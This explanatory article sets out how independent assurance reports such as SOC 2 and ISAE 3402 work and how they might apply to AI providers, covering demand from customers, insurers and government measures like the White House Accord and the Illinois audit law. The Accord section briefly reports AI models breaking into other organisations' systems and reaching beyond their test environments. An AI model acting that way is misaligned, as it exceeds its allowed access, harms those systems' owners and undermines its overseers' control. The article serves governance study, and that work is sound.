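# Independent assurance reports for AI service providers

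## What an assurance report is and how it is produced

In an assurance report, an independent assessor states whether a company's claims about its systems and controls are true, judged against set criteria. A control is a procedure or technical measure that a company uses to limit a risk. Payroll processors and cloud hosts have long given such reports to their customers, who hand over wages or data and can see little of how they are handled. A payroll processor, for example, hires one assessor, usually a firm of licensed accountants, and gives the report to every customer who asks.

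AI providers, the companies that supply AI models or services built on them to other organisations or the public, have a similar relationship with their customers. Whether customers and governments will demand assurance reports from them depends partly on how well a procedure that accountants developed for payroll and data centres suits AI models.

Accountants do this work under written standards. The most general is the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's (IAASB) *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2013), usually cited as ISAE 3000. ISAE 3000 applies to almost anything except past financial statements, from greenhouse gas figures to IT systems. American accountants follow standards from the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), but the core sections of those standards are based on ISAE 3000, according to Journal of Accountancy's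 *Clarified attestation standards issued* (2016).

### The five elements

An assurance engagement, in the IAASB's scheme, has five elements: three parties, a subject matter, criteria, evidence and a written conclusion.

The parties are the company under examination, the assessor and the intended readers. The company can be one of the readers but not the only one, because the report is meant to raise someone else's confidence. The assessor cannot be the company, a reader or the party that commissions the work. The company may commission the work, and usually does, so the readers who most need the report are often absent when the company and the assessor decide what it will cover. The IAASB recognizes this problem and considers an engagement more likely to have a rational purpose if the readers helped choose the criteria.

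The subject matter is what the assessor examines, such as a set of controls. It is easy to confuse with the company's claim about it, for example that the controls work. In an "attestation" engagement, the usual kind for service companies, the company measures the subject matter and makes the claim, and the assessor then gathers evidence on whether the claim is right. In a "direct" engagement, the assessor also does the measuring. In both kinds, people must be able to identify the subject matter and measure it consistently.

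Criteria are the benchmarks for that measurement, and a great deal turns on them. The IAASB's example is customer satisfaction. One company might count the complaints it resolved to the customer's acknowledged satisfaction, while another counts repeat purchases in the three months after a first sale. Both are measuring "satisfaction", and they could easily get different answers. Before accepting the work, then, the assessor has to decide whether the criteria are suitable, which means that they are:

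- relevant: the result helps the readers make decisions;
- complete: they omit no factor that could reasonably affect those decisions;
- reliable: different assessors, in similar circumstances, would get reasonably consistent results;
- neutral: the result is free from bias;
- understandable: the readers can follow the result.

Readers must also be able to see the criteria. If a law or a recognised expert body with an open process issued them, the assessor may presume they are suitable unless something suggests otherwise. Criteria that a company wrote for a particular assessment need more scrutiny. An older American test of suitability, summarised in the Journal of Accountancy, required criteria to be objective, measurable, complete and relevant. If they were not, the assessor had to decline the work.

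An AI provider's claim that "we close a departing employee's account within 24 hours" passes the test, but "our model is fair" fails because, without a specified measure of fairness, two assessors will reach different answers, which makes the criteria unreliable. If the provider picks the measure on which its model happens to do well, the criteria are no longer neutral. A precise measure that everyone accepts may still be incomplete, for example if it covers hiring decisions and the customer wants to use the model for loans.

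A joint report on AI by the AICPA and its Canadian counterpart also lists the lack of suitable criteria among the more prominent obstacles to AI assurance, according to Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance*. The examples are explainability, interpretability and fairness. The IAASB allows an assessor to report on only those aspects of a subject for which suitable criteria exist, making clear where necessary that the report doesn't cover the rest. This is honest, but it doesn't help readers who wanted to know about the other aspects.

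### From acceptance to opinion

A more specific international standard, ISAE 3402, covers controls at companies that serve other companies. Its text appears in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *Assurance Reports on Controls at a Service Organization* (2022). It applies only to controls relevant to customers' financial reporting. SOC 2, the American examination of security and privacy controls, is similar, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Expanding Service Organization Controls Reporting* (2011), so the steps below apply to both.

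Imagine an AI provider that sells a customer-service chatbot and wants to show that former employees cannot read its customers' conversations.

Before accepting an engagement, the assessor checks that it is independent and competent and that the evidence is likely to exist. Under ISAE 3402, the assessor must also decline an engagement whose scope is so narrow that customers would probably find the report useless. The provider agrees to hand over all relevant records and give unrestricted access to its staff. If the provider insists on limits that would clearly prevent the assessor from reaching a conclusion, the assessor must refuse the engagement unless a law requires it.

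The provider then writes a description of its system, including the services it covers, the relevant controls and their purpose. It attaches a signed statement, called the "assertion", that the description is fair, that the controls are suitably designed and, if the report covers a period, that they worked throughout it. In a SOC 2 examination, the provider's management also chooses which services and kinds of control to include and how long a period to cover. The Journal of Accountancy advises management to consider what readers need when making these choices.

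When planning, the assessor works out what could go wrong and how large an error would matter. An error is "material" if it could reasonably be expected to influence the readers' decisions. The assessor then identifies the controls the result depends on and considers whether each would address the risk if people followed it. For example, closing accounts within 24 hours of someone leaving seems a sensible design, provided the provider also knows who has left.

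The assessor then tests the control. Because asking staff whether they follow the rule is not enough, the assessor also uses other procedures, such as watching the control in operation, inspecting records or repeating the step independently. Here the obvious approach is to draw a sample from the personnel department's list of leavers, giving each leaver a chance of selection, and compare the leaving dates with the account logs. Under the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' text, the assessor counts a sampled leaver as a deviation if the log is missing and no other procedure can be used instead. Good results from the previous year do not justify reducing the testing.

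Suppose one leaver's account stayed open for nine days. The assessor investigates why. If one late closure is within the deviation rate the assessor expected and found acceptable, the control can still count as effective. Otherwise the assessor tests more leavers' accounts, looks for another control that meets the same objective, or concludes that this one did not work. The assessor can treat the late closure as an anomaly only in "extremely rare" circumstances, and only with a high degree of certainty that the rest of the population is unaffected.

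Before the assessor signs the report, the provider supplies a letter reaffirming its assertion and disclosing any fraud, design faults or control failures it knows about. If the provider will not reaffirm the assertion, or will not confirm that it handed over everything relevant, the assessor gives no opinion.

Otherwise the opinion takes one of four forms:

- An unqualified opinion (the IAASB's word is "unmodified") states that the provider's claims hold in all material respects.
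- A qualified opinion states that they hold "except for" some particular matter.
- An adverse opinion states that they do not hold, because the faults are both material and pervasive.
- A disclaimer gives no opinion, because the assessor could not get enough evidence and the gap might matter throughout.

The PCAOB's *AS 3105*, a standard from the American regulator of listed companies' auditors, uses the same "except for" wording for financial statements. In the chatbot example, the single late closure would probably leave the opinion unqualified. A qualified opinion would be more likely if the provider had never closed contractors' accounts, and an adverse opinion would be more likely if its access controls had failed generally. If somebody had deleted the logs, the assessor might have to disclaim an opinion.

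The standards state that even a clean opinion has limits. The IAASB describes evidence as ordinarily "persuasive rather than conclusive". An opinion on a process covers a past date or period and does not cover whether the process will keep working. The assessor has no duty to keep testing after the date of the report.

### How much assurance, and over what

Assurance comes in two levels, reasonable and limited. For reasonable assurance, the assessor gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, and gives a positive opinion: "In our opinion, the entity has complied, in all material respects, with XYZ law". For limited assurance, the assessor does less work, perhaps testing fewer items and relying more on questions and comparisons of figures, and states only that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest a material error. The assessor must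 state in the report that limited assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance. The difference varies considerably because the IAASB lets limited assurance range from just above "clearly more than inconsequential" to just below reasonable.

Criteria that are unsuitable for reasonable assurance are also unsuitable for limited assurance, and an assessor who cannot find the evidence needed for reasonable assurance may not switch to limited assurance for that reason. A provider therefore cannot get a claim such as "our model is fair" assured by asking for a weaker report.

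Reports also differ in the time they cover. A Type 1 report gives an opinion on the description and design of controls at one date. A Type 2 report adds an opinion on whether the controls worked over a period, and lists the assessor's tests and their results. A customer reading a Type 1 report on the chatbot would learn that a sensible rule about leavers existed on 1 March. The customer would need a Type 2 report to learn whether anyone followed the rule, and could find the nine-day lapse there even if the opinion was unqualified. A Type 2 report is more useful, but its value depends on the length of the period, and the Journal of Accountancy identified no generally accepted minimum for SOC 2 in 2011.

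The chatbot provider may rent its servers from a cloud host and its model from a developer. Suppliers like these, on which the provider's own service depends, are called subservice organisations, and a report can deal with them in two ways. Under the inclusive method, the assessor examines the supplier's relevant controls along with the provider's. Under the carve-out method, the provider describes what the supplier does, but the report excludes the supplier's controls. The assessor examines only how the provider monitors the supplier, which may involve only reading the supplier's own assurance report. A customer who receives a carve-out report and wants assurance about the model developer's controls therefore has to find a separate report on the developer, if one exists.

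The provider may design its service on the assumption that customers will take some measures themselves, such as removing ex-employees' logins. The standards call these measures "complementary user entity controls". The provider lists them in its description if its own objectives depend on them. The assessor does not test them, and has to warn readers that the provider's controls achieve their aims only if the customers' controls also work.

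### From SAS 70 to the SOC reports

The American reports grew out of financial auditing. An accountant auditing a company that had outsourced its payroll needed to know whether the payroll processor's figures were sound. The Journal of Accountancy's *Replacing SAS 70* (2010) recounts that, from 1992, the guidance for this was an auditing standard called SAS 70. SAS 70 reports covered only services that could affect customers' financial statements, but customers soon wanted more from them. The accounting firm Marcum (2011) complained that people commonly believed, wrongly, that a company could become "SAS 70 certified" and that a SAS 70 report was a security audit.

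In June 2011 a new American standard, SSAE 16, replaced SAS 70 and brought American practice closer to ISAE 3402, which took effect at the same time. (A further revision, SSAE 18, followed in 2017.) The AICPA also introduced a family of reports called SOC, now short for System and Organization Controls, to give customers who wanted to know about security a report meant for that purpose.

| Report | What it covers | Criteria | Who may read it |
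|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 1 | Controls that matter for customers' financial reporting | Control objectives in the company's description | The company, its customers and their financial auditors |
| SOC 2 | Controls over security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy | Trust Services Criteria | Readers with enough knowledge of the system, including customers, prospective customers and regulators |
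| SOC 3 | The same ground as SOC 2, in much less detail | Trust Services Criteria | Anyone |
| ISAE 3402 | The same ground as SOC 1 | Control objectives in the company's description | Customers and their financial auditors |
| ISAE 3000 | Any suitable subject other than past financial statements | Any criteria that pass the five-part test | Depends on the engagement |

SOC 1 and ISAE 3402 are similar enough that one report can satisfy both, and the AICPA's *Illustrative Service Auditor's Report* is a model for such a report. The table lists no separate international standard beside SOC 2, but an assessor using the international standards would do that kind of work under ISAE 3000. The Trust Services Criteria are the AICPA's benchmarks, and proposed additions would extend them to AI. A company can post a SOC 3 report on its website, but the Journal of Accountancy warned that it would often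 lack the detail a customer needs.

The SOC for Cybersecurity examination treats suppliers differently from other SOC examinations. According to *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), management is responsible for every control in its cybersecurity programme, no matter who operates it, and must describe them all. The carve-out is therefore a convention of reports on service companies, and the AICPA has already designed one examination without it.

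The AICPA's Auditing Standards Board is revising the general standards that underlie all the American reports. It published drafts in February and March 2026, which would apply to engagements beginning on or after 15 June 2029. The Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes* (2026) explains that accountants have been borrowing from other standards to fill gaps as clients ask for assurance on new subjects. The only new subject-specific sections concern sustainability. AICPA (2026) also lists digital assets and cybersecurity among the areas of growing demand, but not AI, so an AI engagement would presumably continue under the general rules.

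One objection to the drafts would also apply to AI. GAO (2026), the audit office of the US Congress, supported the overall approach but thought the limited-assurance section on sustainability required so much work that readers might mistake the result for a stronger form of assurance. GAO argued that the accountant should carry out the full examination if limited assurance is not enough.

### What does not count as assurance

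People use "AI audit" and "AI assurance" for many different services, as Accounting Today notes, and some firms selling them do not follow the standards that bind accountants. In the Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*, Danielle Supkis Cheek of the software company Caseware says many places regulate the term "assurance", so her company uses "evaluation report" instead.

Consulting is the easiest service to distinguish from assurance, because a consultant who reviews an AI provider's security and recommends changes works for the provider's benefit and owes no conclusion to anyone else. In an "agreed-upon procedures" engagement, an accountant carries out steps chosen in advance and reports the facts without a conclusion, so readers have to draw their own.

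Certification is closer to an assurance report, because a certifying body concludes that a company or product meets a standard. But the customer usually sees a certificate with little information about what the body tested or what went wrong. arc42's *SOC 2* points out that SOC 2 produces a report rather than a certificate, unlike the security standard ISO/IEC 27001. The AI schemes ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 also produce certificates.

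Model evaluation means giving a model a set of tasks and scoring its answers, while red-teaming means trying to make the system misbehave. Either may reveal far more about a model than an accountant's sample of account logs would. But a score alone doesn't establish whether the model is good enough, and a red team that fails to break a system in two weeks might have succeeded with more time. For either to support an assurance report, somebody has to state beforehand what result would be acceptable, and an independent assessor has to judge the evidence for readers outside the company. If an AI provider publishes its own test scores, for example, an assessor could check whether it ran the tests as it describes and reported all the results.

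## Why customers and insurers ask AI providers for reports

A company that buys a chatbot service can read the contract and sales material and question the provider's staff, but it can't inspect the provider's account logs. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) cites the economist George Akerlof, who described this kind of problem in 1970 using car sales. A buyer who can't trust the seller about a car's condition may not buy it, even if the car is good. The buyer could pay a mechanic to inspect it first, but the next interested buyer would have to pay a mechanic too.

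With an assurance report, the provider pays for one inspection and every buyer can read the result. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) adds that an outside assessor can judge the risks without compromising the company's security. For example, an AI provider might show one assessor exactly how it protects its servers, but showing 200 customers would make the servers easier to attack.

### Two hundred questionnaires or one examination

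The usual alternative to a report is a security questionnaire. The customer's staff write it, wait for the provider's answers and decide whether they are good enough. As an invented example, suppose a chatbot provider has 200 customers and each spends 20 hours on this, or 4,000 hours in total. If one SOC 2 examination takes the assessor and the provider a combined 600 hours, and each customer needs 2 hours to read the report, the total falls to 1,000 hours.

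The saving depends on the number of customers, because the examination takes 600 hours however many read the report. It also depends on whether they accept the report in place of the questionnaire. If they read the report and still send the questionnaire, the total hours go up.

| Customers | Questionnaires only | Report only | Report and questionnaires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 hours | 620 hours | 820 hours |
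| 34 | 680 hours | 668 hours | 1,348 hours |
| 200 | 4,000 hours | 1,000 hours | 5,000 hours |

In this example, the report starts to save time once there are 34 customers. The provider pays for the examination, but most of the saving in the table goes to the customers. The provider therefore needs another reason to pay, such as extra sales or the time its own staff would save by not answering questionnaires, which the table leaves out.

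Standard questionnaires also save time, because a provider can prepare most of the answers once. State of AI's *Enterprise AI Due Diligence* notes that one such questionnaire, the 2026 edition of the Shared Assessments SIG Workbook, now maps to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. But the answers are still the provider's own claims, whereas an assessor would check a sample of the logs. Neither a questionnaire nor an assessor's report helps much with questions that only one customer has. For example, a shop may want to know whether the chatbot explains the shop's refund rules correctly, but the other 199 customers have different rules.

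*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) makes the same case for the most advanced models, which few customers could evaluate for themselves. It also argues that if a deployment goes wrong, a customer who relied on a recognised independent assessment can document that it took reasonable care. These arguments are about what good audits would do, and there is less evidence about what buyers do now.

### Why a careful provider wants an examination, and when it stops helping

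Suppose two providers sell similar chatbots at the same price, but only one reliably closes former employees' accounts. If customers can't tell which, the careful provider spends money on controls without winning any customers for it. A report helps that provider only if the careless one couldn't get the same report just as easily. In an honest Type 2 examination, the careless provider would have to fix its controls first or risk a qualified opinion. Once several careful providers have reports, customers may start to have doubts about providers without one. *Frontier AI Auditing* expects the advantage to be greatest in sales to governments and regulated industries.

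These reports are useful only if somebody reads them. If a purchasing department only records "SOC 2: yes", a report with a qualified opinion or a very narrow scope counts for as much as a thorough, clean one. Providers then have an incentive to choose the quickest and cheapest assessor, and assessors who test carefully lose business. *The $300 million compliance factory that certified nothing*, a newsletter article, argues that this is already normal. It claims, perhaps with some exaggeration, that most buyers who see a SOC 2 badge never ask for the full report, which may run to 80 pages, and that few of those who read it could tell real controls from ones that exist only for show.

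IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) describes an anonymous whistleblower's accusations against Delve, a startup that sells compliance software. The whistleblower accused Delve of fabricating evidence for SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 security certificates, and of sending customers to audit firms that approved the results without proper checks. Delve denies this, saying that independent auditors are responsible for the opinions and that the supposedly pre-filled evidence consisted of standard templates. If the accusations are true, hundreds of companies may be relying on reports that don't describe their real controls. IANS Research also warns that companies that relied on the reports may be legally liable, which gives buyers a practical reason to read the reports they receive.

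### What buyers put in their contracts

The clearest example of a contractual demand is Microsoft's *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2026), which requires every company that supplies Microsoft with AI systems to provide independent assurance. The supplier can hire an assessor to examine it against Section K, the AI part of Microsoft's data protection requirements, or submit an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The rule applies to companies that develop AI systems and to those that run or integrate systems built by others.

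Microsoft can enforce this through its purchasing tools, which check a supplier's compliance status before a deal can go ahead. A supplier that leaves new compliance tasks unfinished for 90 days also risks losing its account in Microsoft's payment system. The programme covers suppliers worldwide, according to Microsoft's *SSPA* page, and a new supplier cannot start work until it has completed the process.

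Microsoft does not let suppliers of AI systems just attest to their own compliance. It sometimes allows this for a supplier that processes ordinary personal data at its own site, provided that the supplier uses no subcontractors and the work involves no highly confidential data, online software, web hosting or health records.

Schellman's *Microsoft DPR v12* (2026) explains that the latest version of the rules, from March 2026, extends the requirement for independent assurance to companies that deploy AI, so more suppliers need an assessor. Microsoft also stopped requiring suppliers to red-team AI systems before deployment and to identify demographic groups that the system might serve badly, so on those two points it asks for less evidence of how their AI behaves. Schellman sells these assessments, so it has an interest in suppliers taking the rules seriously.

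An assessment against Section K also has a drawback for the supplier, because Microsoft wrote the criteria for its own purchases. If ten large buyers each wrote their own criteria, a provider might need ten examinations and lose the saving from a shared report. A provider that chooses the ISO/IEC 42001 option can show every customer the same certificate, although a certificate gives less detail than a report. Microsoft is also an unusual buyer because it sells AI itself and has enough purchasing power to impose a compliance programme on its suppliers, so its rules don't show what a mid-sized insurer or a hospital would write into a contract.

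### What buyers say in surveys

Surveys cover more companies, but most don't measure demand for reports from AI providers. The most useful one is less encouraging for assessors than Microsoft's rules. State of AI summarises this September 2025 survey of 136 organisations by Ethisphere, SpeakUp and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Only 15% included AI clauses in their codes of conduct for vendors, and 14% had audited even half of their vendors. State of AI predicts that 70% will require evidence by 2027, which would be a very fast rise from 15%.

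The most impressive figure comes from KPMG, which sells assurance. Its *What does it mean to "assure AI" in finance?* (2026) reports that 94% of organisations "already rely on third-party assurance providers", but gives no sample size with the figure and doesn't say what these providers examine. The survey was about AI in companies' own finance departments, so a respondent could presumably have answered yes without ever asking an AI provider for a report.

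Grant Thornton, another accounting firm that sells assurance, surveyed 950 senior business leaders for its *2026 AI Impact Survey Report* (2026). Most lacked strong confidence that their organisation could pass an independent audit of its AI governance within 90 days. This measures how ready leaders think their companies are for an audit. It is consistent with strong demand for assurance, but also with nobody ever having asked these companies for an audit.

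Boards don't seem to be pressing the matter either. CPA Practice Advisor's *74% of Enterprises Say They Are Audit-Ready for AI* reports a survey in which only 36% of boards regularly discussed the risks of AI from outside suppliers.

### How many AI providers already have something to show

Ordinary security reports are common among the large providers. State of AI lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google Cloud and Salesforce as holding SOC 2 Type 2 reports. The scope of these reports varies, and they generally leave out consumer products, so customers should check that a provider's report covers the service they are buying. It would be hard to count all SOC 2 reports because companies share them only with selected readers.

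Certificates for older standards are easier to count. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) lists 96,709 certificates for ISO/IEC 27001, the security standard, but doesn't cover ISO/IEC 42001, the AI standard. Information about AI certificates comes mostly from individual announcements. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced accredited certification for four of its AI services in November 2024 and says it was the first major cloud provider to do so. A follow-up audit a year later produced no findings. Microsoft has a certificate for its Copilot assistant in Microsoft 365.

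AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), is newer still. ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, holds the certificate, and so does Fieldguide, which sells AI software to auditors. CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* mentions that Fieldguide already had a SOC 2 Type 2 report and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Providers can therefore get all three, but these examples don't show how many have tried.

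### The large accounting firms enter the market

The accounting firms evidently expect demand to grow. In June 2025 Deloitte, EY and PwC told the Financial Times that they were preparing AI assurance services. *Big Four firms race to develop audits for AI products* (Kissin, 2025) compared this to how the firms had earlier profited from checking companies' environmental and social figures. Kissin cites government research that found higher demand in Britain in financial services, life sciences and pharmaceuticals. Hundreds of British firms already supplied some form of AI assurance, but most of it came from AI developers themselves, and some amounted to light advice or a check against a single law. A few months later, Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), a policy paper on the obstacles to a trustworthy independent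 market.

EY was more cautious than its rivals. Pragasen Morgan, its UK technology risk leader, said the firms were "quite a way away" from giving unequivocal assurance of an AI model. One reason was that models change and don't always react the same way to the same situation. Another was that an accounting firm could face large claims if it vouched for a product that then failed.

The services that have appeared since then mostly stay on safer ground:

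- PwC sells an "AI Risk Report", which it prepares under AICPA standards. According to PwC's *Building trust in your AI systems*, the report gives evidence on how a company designs, deploys and manages its AI systems. PwC names companies that sell AI tools to other businesses as likely clients.
- KPMG announced its services in September 2025. Bramwell (2025), in *KPMG Boosts AI Trust Services with New AI Assurance Offerings*, lists formal attestation alongside model validation, risk assessments and hands-on testing. The frameworks KPMG names for attestation include SOC, FedRAMP (for cloud services to the American government) and HITRUST (widely used in health care), all of which predate the current wave of AI products.
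- Deloitte (2026) announced an expanded service in August 2026 that combines advice with assurance. It includes help with designing AI governance, workshops and strategy, as well as "third-party assurance reporting such as SOC reports".

PwC's report is the closest of the three to a distinct AI assurance product. With the other two, a customer would still have to ask whether the firm gave an opinion or only advice, for example if a provider said it "used Deloitte's AI assurance services". None of the three firms describes a general opinion that a model is safe, which is consistent with Morgan's caution.

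The launches are weak evidence of demand, because firms also launch services to create demand. Some assessors also campaign for tougher rules. In Fortune in November 2026, Avani Desai, Schellman's chief executive, criticised a "giant loophole" in a White House AI agreement. Desai (2026) asks in *Schellman CEO* who audits the AI auditors, and the article discloses that Schellman sells the kind of accredited assurance she discusses.

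### How insurers add to the demand

An insurer has the same problem as a customer, with more money at stake. Suppose it covers equal numbers of careful AI providers, with expected losses of $10,000 a year each, and careless ones, with expected losses of $50,000 (the figures are again invented). If it can't tell them apart, it has to charge everyone at least $30,000 a year to break even. Many careful providers will find that too expensive and leave. That leaves mainly careless ones, so the insurer has to raise the price towards $50,000. Credible evidence about each provider would let it charge the careful ones less and keep them.

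Many insurers have instead started to exclude AI. Ordinary business policies used to cover some AI losses because they didn't mention them. According to the law firm Fenwick, insurers are now making their position explicit, sometimes by granting cover but more often by excluding it. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, a Verisk company that writes standard policy wording (unrelated to the ISO of ISO/IEC 42001), introduced exclusions for generative AI. One of them, described in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes a definition of generative AI broad enough to cover any system that learns from data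 and can create text, images, audio, video or code. If a shop's chatbot libels someone, the shop's ordinary policy might therefore not pay.

Insurers don't have to use these forms, but Jones Day (2026), another law firm, expects them to spread because the industry relies heavily on standard wording. It also says that the insurer Berkley has written its own "absolute" AI exclusion, but that cyber or property policies may still cover some losses. In July 2026 nobody knew how many policies would contain an exclusion. The lawyer Alana McMullin told Carrier Management (2026) that she expected insurers to adopt the forms quickly, while Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write them, pointed out that any new form attracts a lot of interest.

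An exclusion can lead to demand for reports only indirectly. A customer without cover may ask the AI provider to accept more of the liability or to carry its own insurance. The provider then has to convince a specialist insurer that it is a reasonable risk, which has already created some demand for testing. The startup AIUC offers a standard, an audit and insurance together. One argument for combining them, given in Fortune (2025), is that insurers can often make companies take particular precautions.

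ElevenLabs is an early case. According to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*, its tests used scenarios based on real AI failures, including made-up answers and "prompt injection" (instructions hidden in text an AI system reads). ElevenLabs says the certification allowed "leading insurers" to write AI-specific cover for the first time. The tests covered the agents' behavior, which is closer to the insurer's risk than the account logs covered by a SOC 2 report. But one company's announcement isn't enough to show that insurers generally will ask for such tests, or that certified agents cause fewer losses.

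### Reasons to doubt that demand will grow

Many buyers may be satisfied with the security reports AI providers already have. Secjuice's *AI Vendor Vetting* found that a good number of AI vendors had SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates, but that solid documentation of how they develop AI was strangely absent. Its reviewer doesn't often expect an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and would settle for a good web page explaining the vendor's practices. If reviewers accept such a page, a provider has little reason to pay for an examination.

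Large providers can also decide what to offer. Microsoft provides its Copilot certificate and audit report through a customer portal, which is efficient and gives every customer the same documents. A small company that wants something else tested has little leverage, since losing one subscription would hardly affect Microsoft. Microsoft's own suppliers, by contrast, have to meet whatever requirements it sets. Demand for assurance is therefore likely to have the most effect where the buyer is large and the AI provider is small.

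Those small providers are also the ones that will struggle to pay for a report. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one assessor charges $15,000 for a SOC 2 examination and another charges $6,000. A startup with ten customers each paying $5,000 a year would spend 30% of its annual revenue on the first or 12% on the second, before counting its own staff's time. In the earlier example, ten customers were also too few for the report to save any time overall, so the startup would need to win new business with it.

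The costs add up if one buyer asks for SOC 2, another for ISO/IEC 42001, and an insurer for AIUC-1. Fieldguide has all three, but a company with a handful of staff may have to pick one and lose the customers who wanted another. Microsoft has made this slightly easier by accepting ISO/IEC 42001 in place of its own AI assessment and, according to Schellman, by no longer insisting on its preferred assessors for Section K.

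## What governments require or propose

Governments can require large AI providers to hire an assessor, which customers with little bargaining power can't do, but few governments have done so yet. In the United States, Illinois has passed a law that will require independent audits of the largest model developers from 2028, six companies have made a voluntary pledge to the White House, and members of Congress have drafted legislation that would go further. The European Union requires an outside assessment for some AI systems and lets companies assess themselves for most of the rest. New York City has required audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, so employers' responses can already be studied.

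Most of the American measures concern "frontier" models, the most powerful kind, and the risk that one of them contributes to a catastrophe. Customers usually have other concerns. A hospital choosing a chatbot, for example, may want to know whether the provider's former employees can open its patients' conversations, which a frontier audit might not cover.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page pledge. ("Super intelligence" is the term Trump ordered federal agencies to use for AI on the same day.) The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, although the White House now lists SpaceX in place of xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and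 deploy frontier models:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as intended), including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure they don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
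4. An independent committee of the board oversees all this and receives reports from the internal and external auditors.

Recent incidents gave the companies reason to mention break-ins. Mascellino recounts that Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation, and that Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

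The Accord is a pledge that creates no new legal requirements, though according to its text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president also praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

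The Accord originally had no dates, but the White House published some in December. *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. There is no deadline for finishing an audit, so a company could meet every deadline before any auditing has begun.

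The order of these dates is odd, because the companies are to hire their auditors a month before the standards have to exist. Under the accountants' standards, an assessor considers whether the criteria are suitable before accepting the work. The companies will also write the AI standards themselves. The auditor's job is unclear too. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, it is to "monitor model safety", but the Accord's third layer is about whether the company's controls work. An assessor could check the controls by testing alarms and inspecting records, whereas monitoring model safety seems to involve watching the models.

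Under the four layers, the auditor reports to the board committee. Customers and regulators have no right to a copy, so the Accord may lead to many assessments but no report that a customer can use. The Accord also does not define who is qualified to be the auditor, an omission Desai criticizes.

### The audit duty in Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) into law on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). California and New York already required large developers to publish safety frameworks, which set out how they manage catastrophic risks. The Illinois law uses nearly the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), but adds an independent audit every year.

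The duty covers very few companies and only extreme risks. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a "large frontier developer" must have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

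From 1 January 2028, such a developer must publish and follow a framework that covers ten topics, including its capability thresholds, its security for unreleased models and its internal use of models. The auditor examines whether the developer has "substantially complied" with this part of the law, including the requirement to follow its own framework.

Suppose a developer's framework contains the rule "we test every model for help with biological weapons, and we delay release if it scores above 70%". An auditor can check that the developer tested every model and delayed those that scored above 70%, just as an auditor can check whether a payroll company closed its leavers' accounts on time. But the developer chose the 70% threshold. If a model that scores 40% is already dangerous, the developer could follow its rule, get a clean report and still release a dangerous model. In the accountants'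 terms, the criteria may be reliable without being neutral or complete. The ten topics limit this problem a little because a developer can't leave out thresholds, but they don't specify what any threshold should be.

The law is fairly open about who may do the audit. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie payment to the result. An accounting firm with hired specialists could presumably qualify, as could a specialist testing organisation that knows how to audit.

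The auditor must receive all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. These restrictions could conflict with the law's requirement that the audit follow generally accepted auditing standards, under which an assessor should document the evidence behind a conclusion.

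The report must describe any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls in detail and explain the audit's methods. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency. If officials ask for access, the developer may still make the redactions the law permits, for example to protect trade secrets or security. It must describe and justify what it removed.

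The audit section sets no penalty for an unfavourable finding, but the report would give the attorney general a written account of what the developer did wrong. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the penalties as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and says only the attorney general can enforce them.

### Bills in Congress

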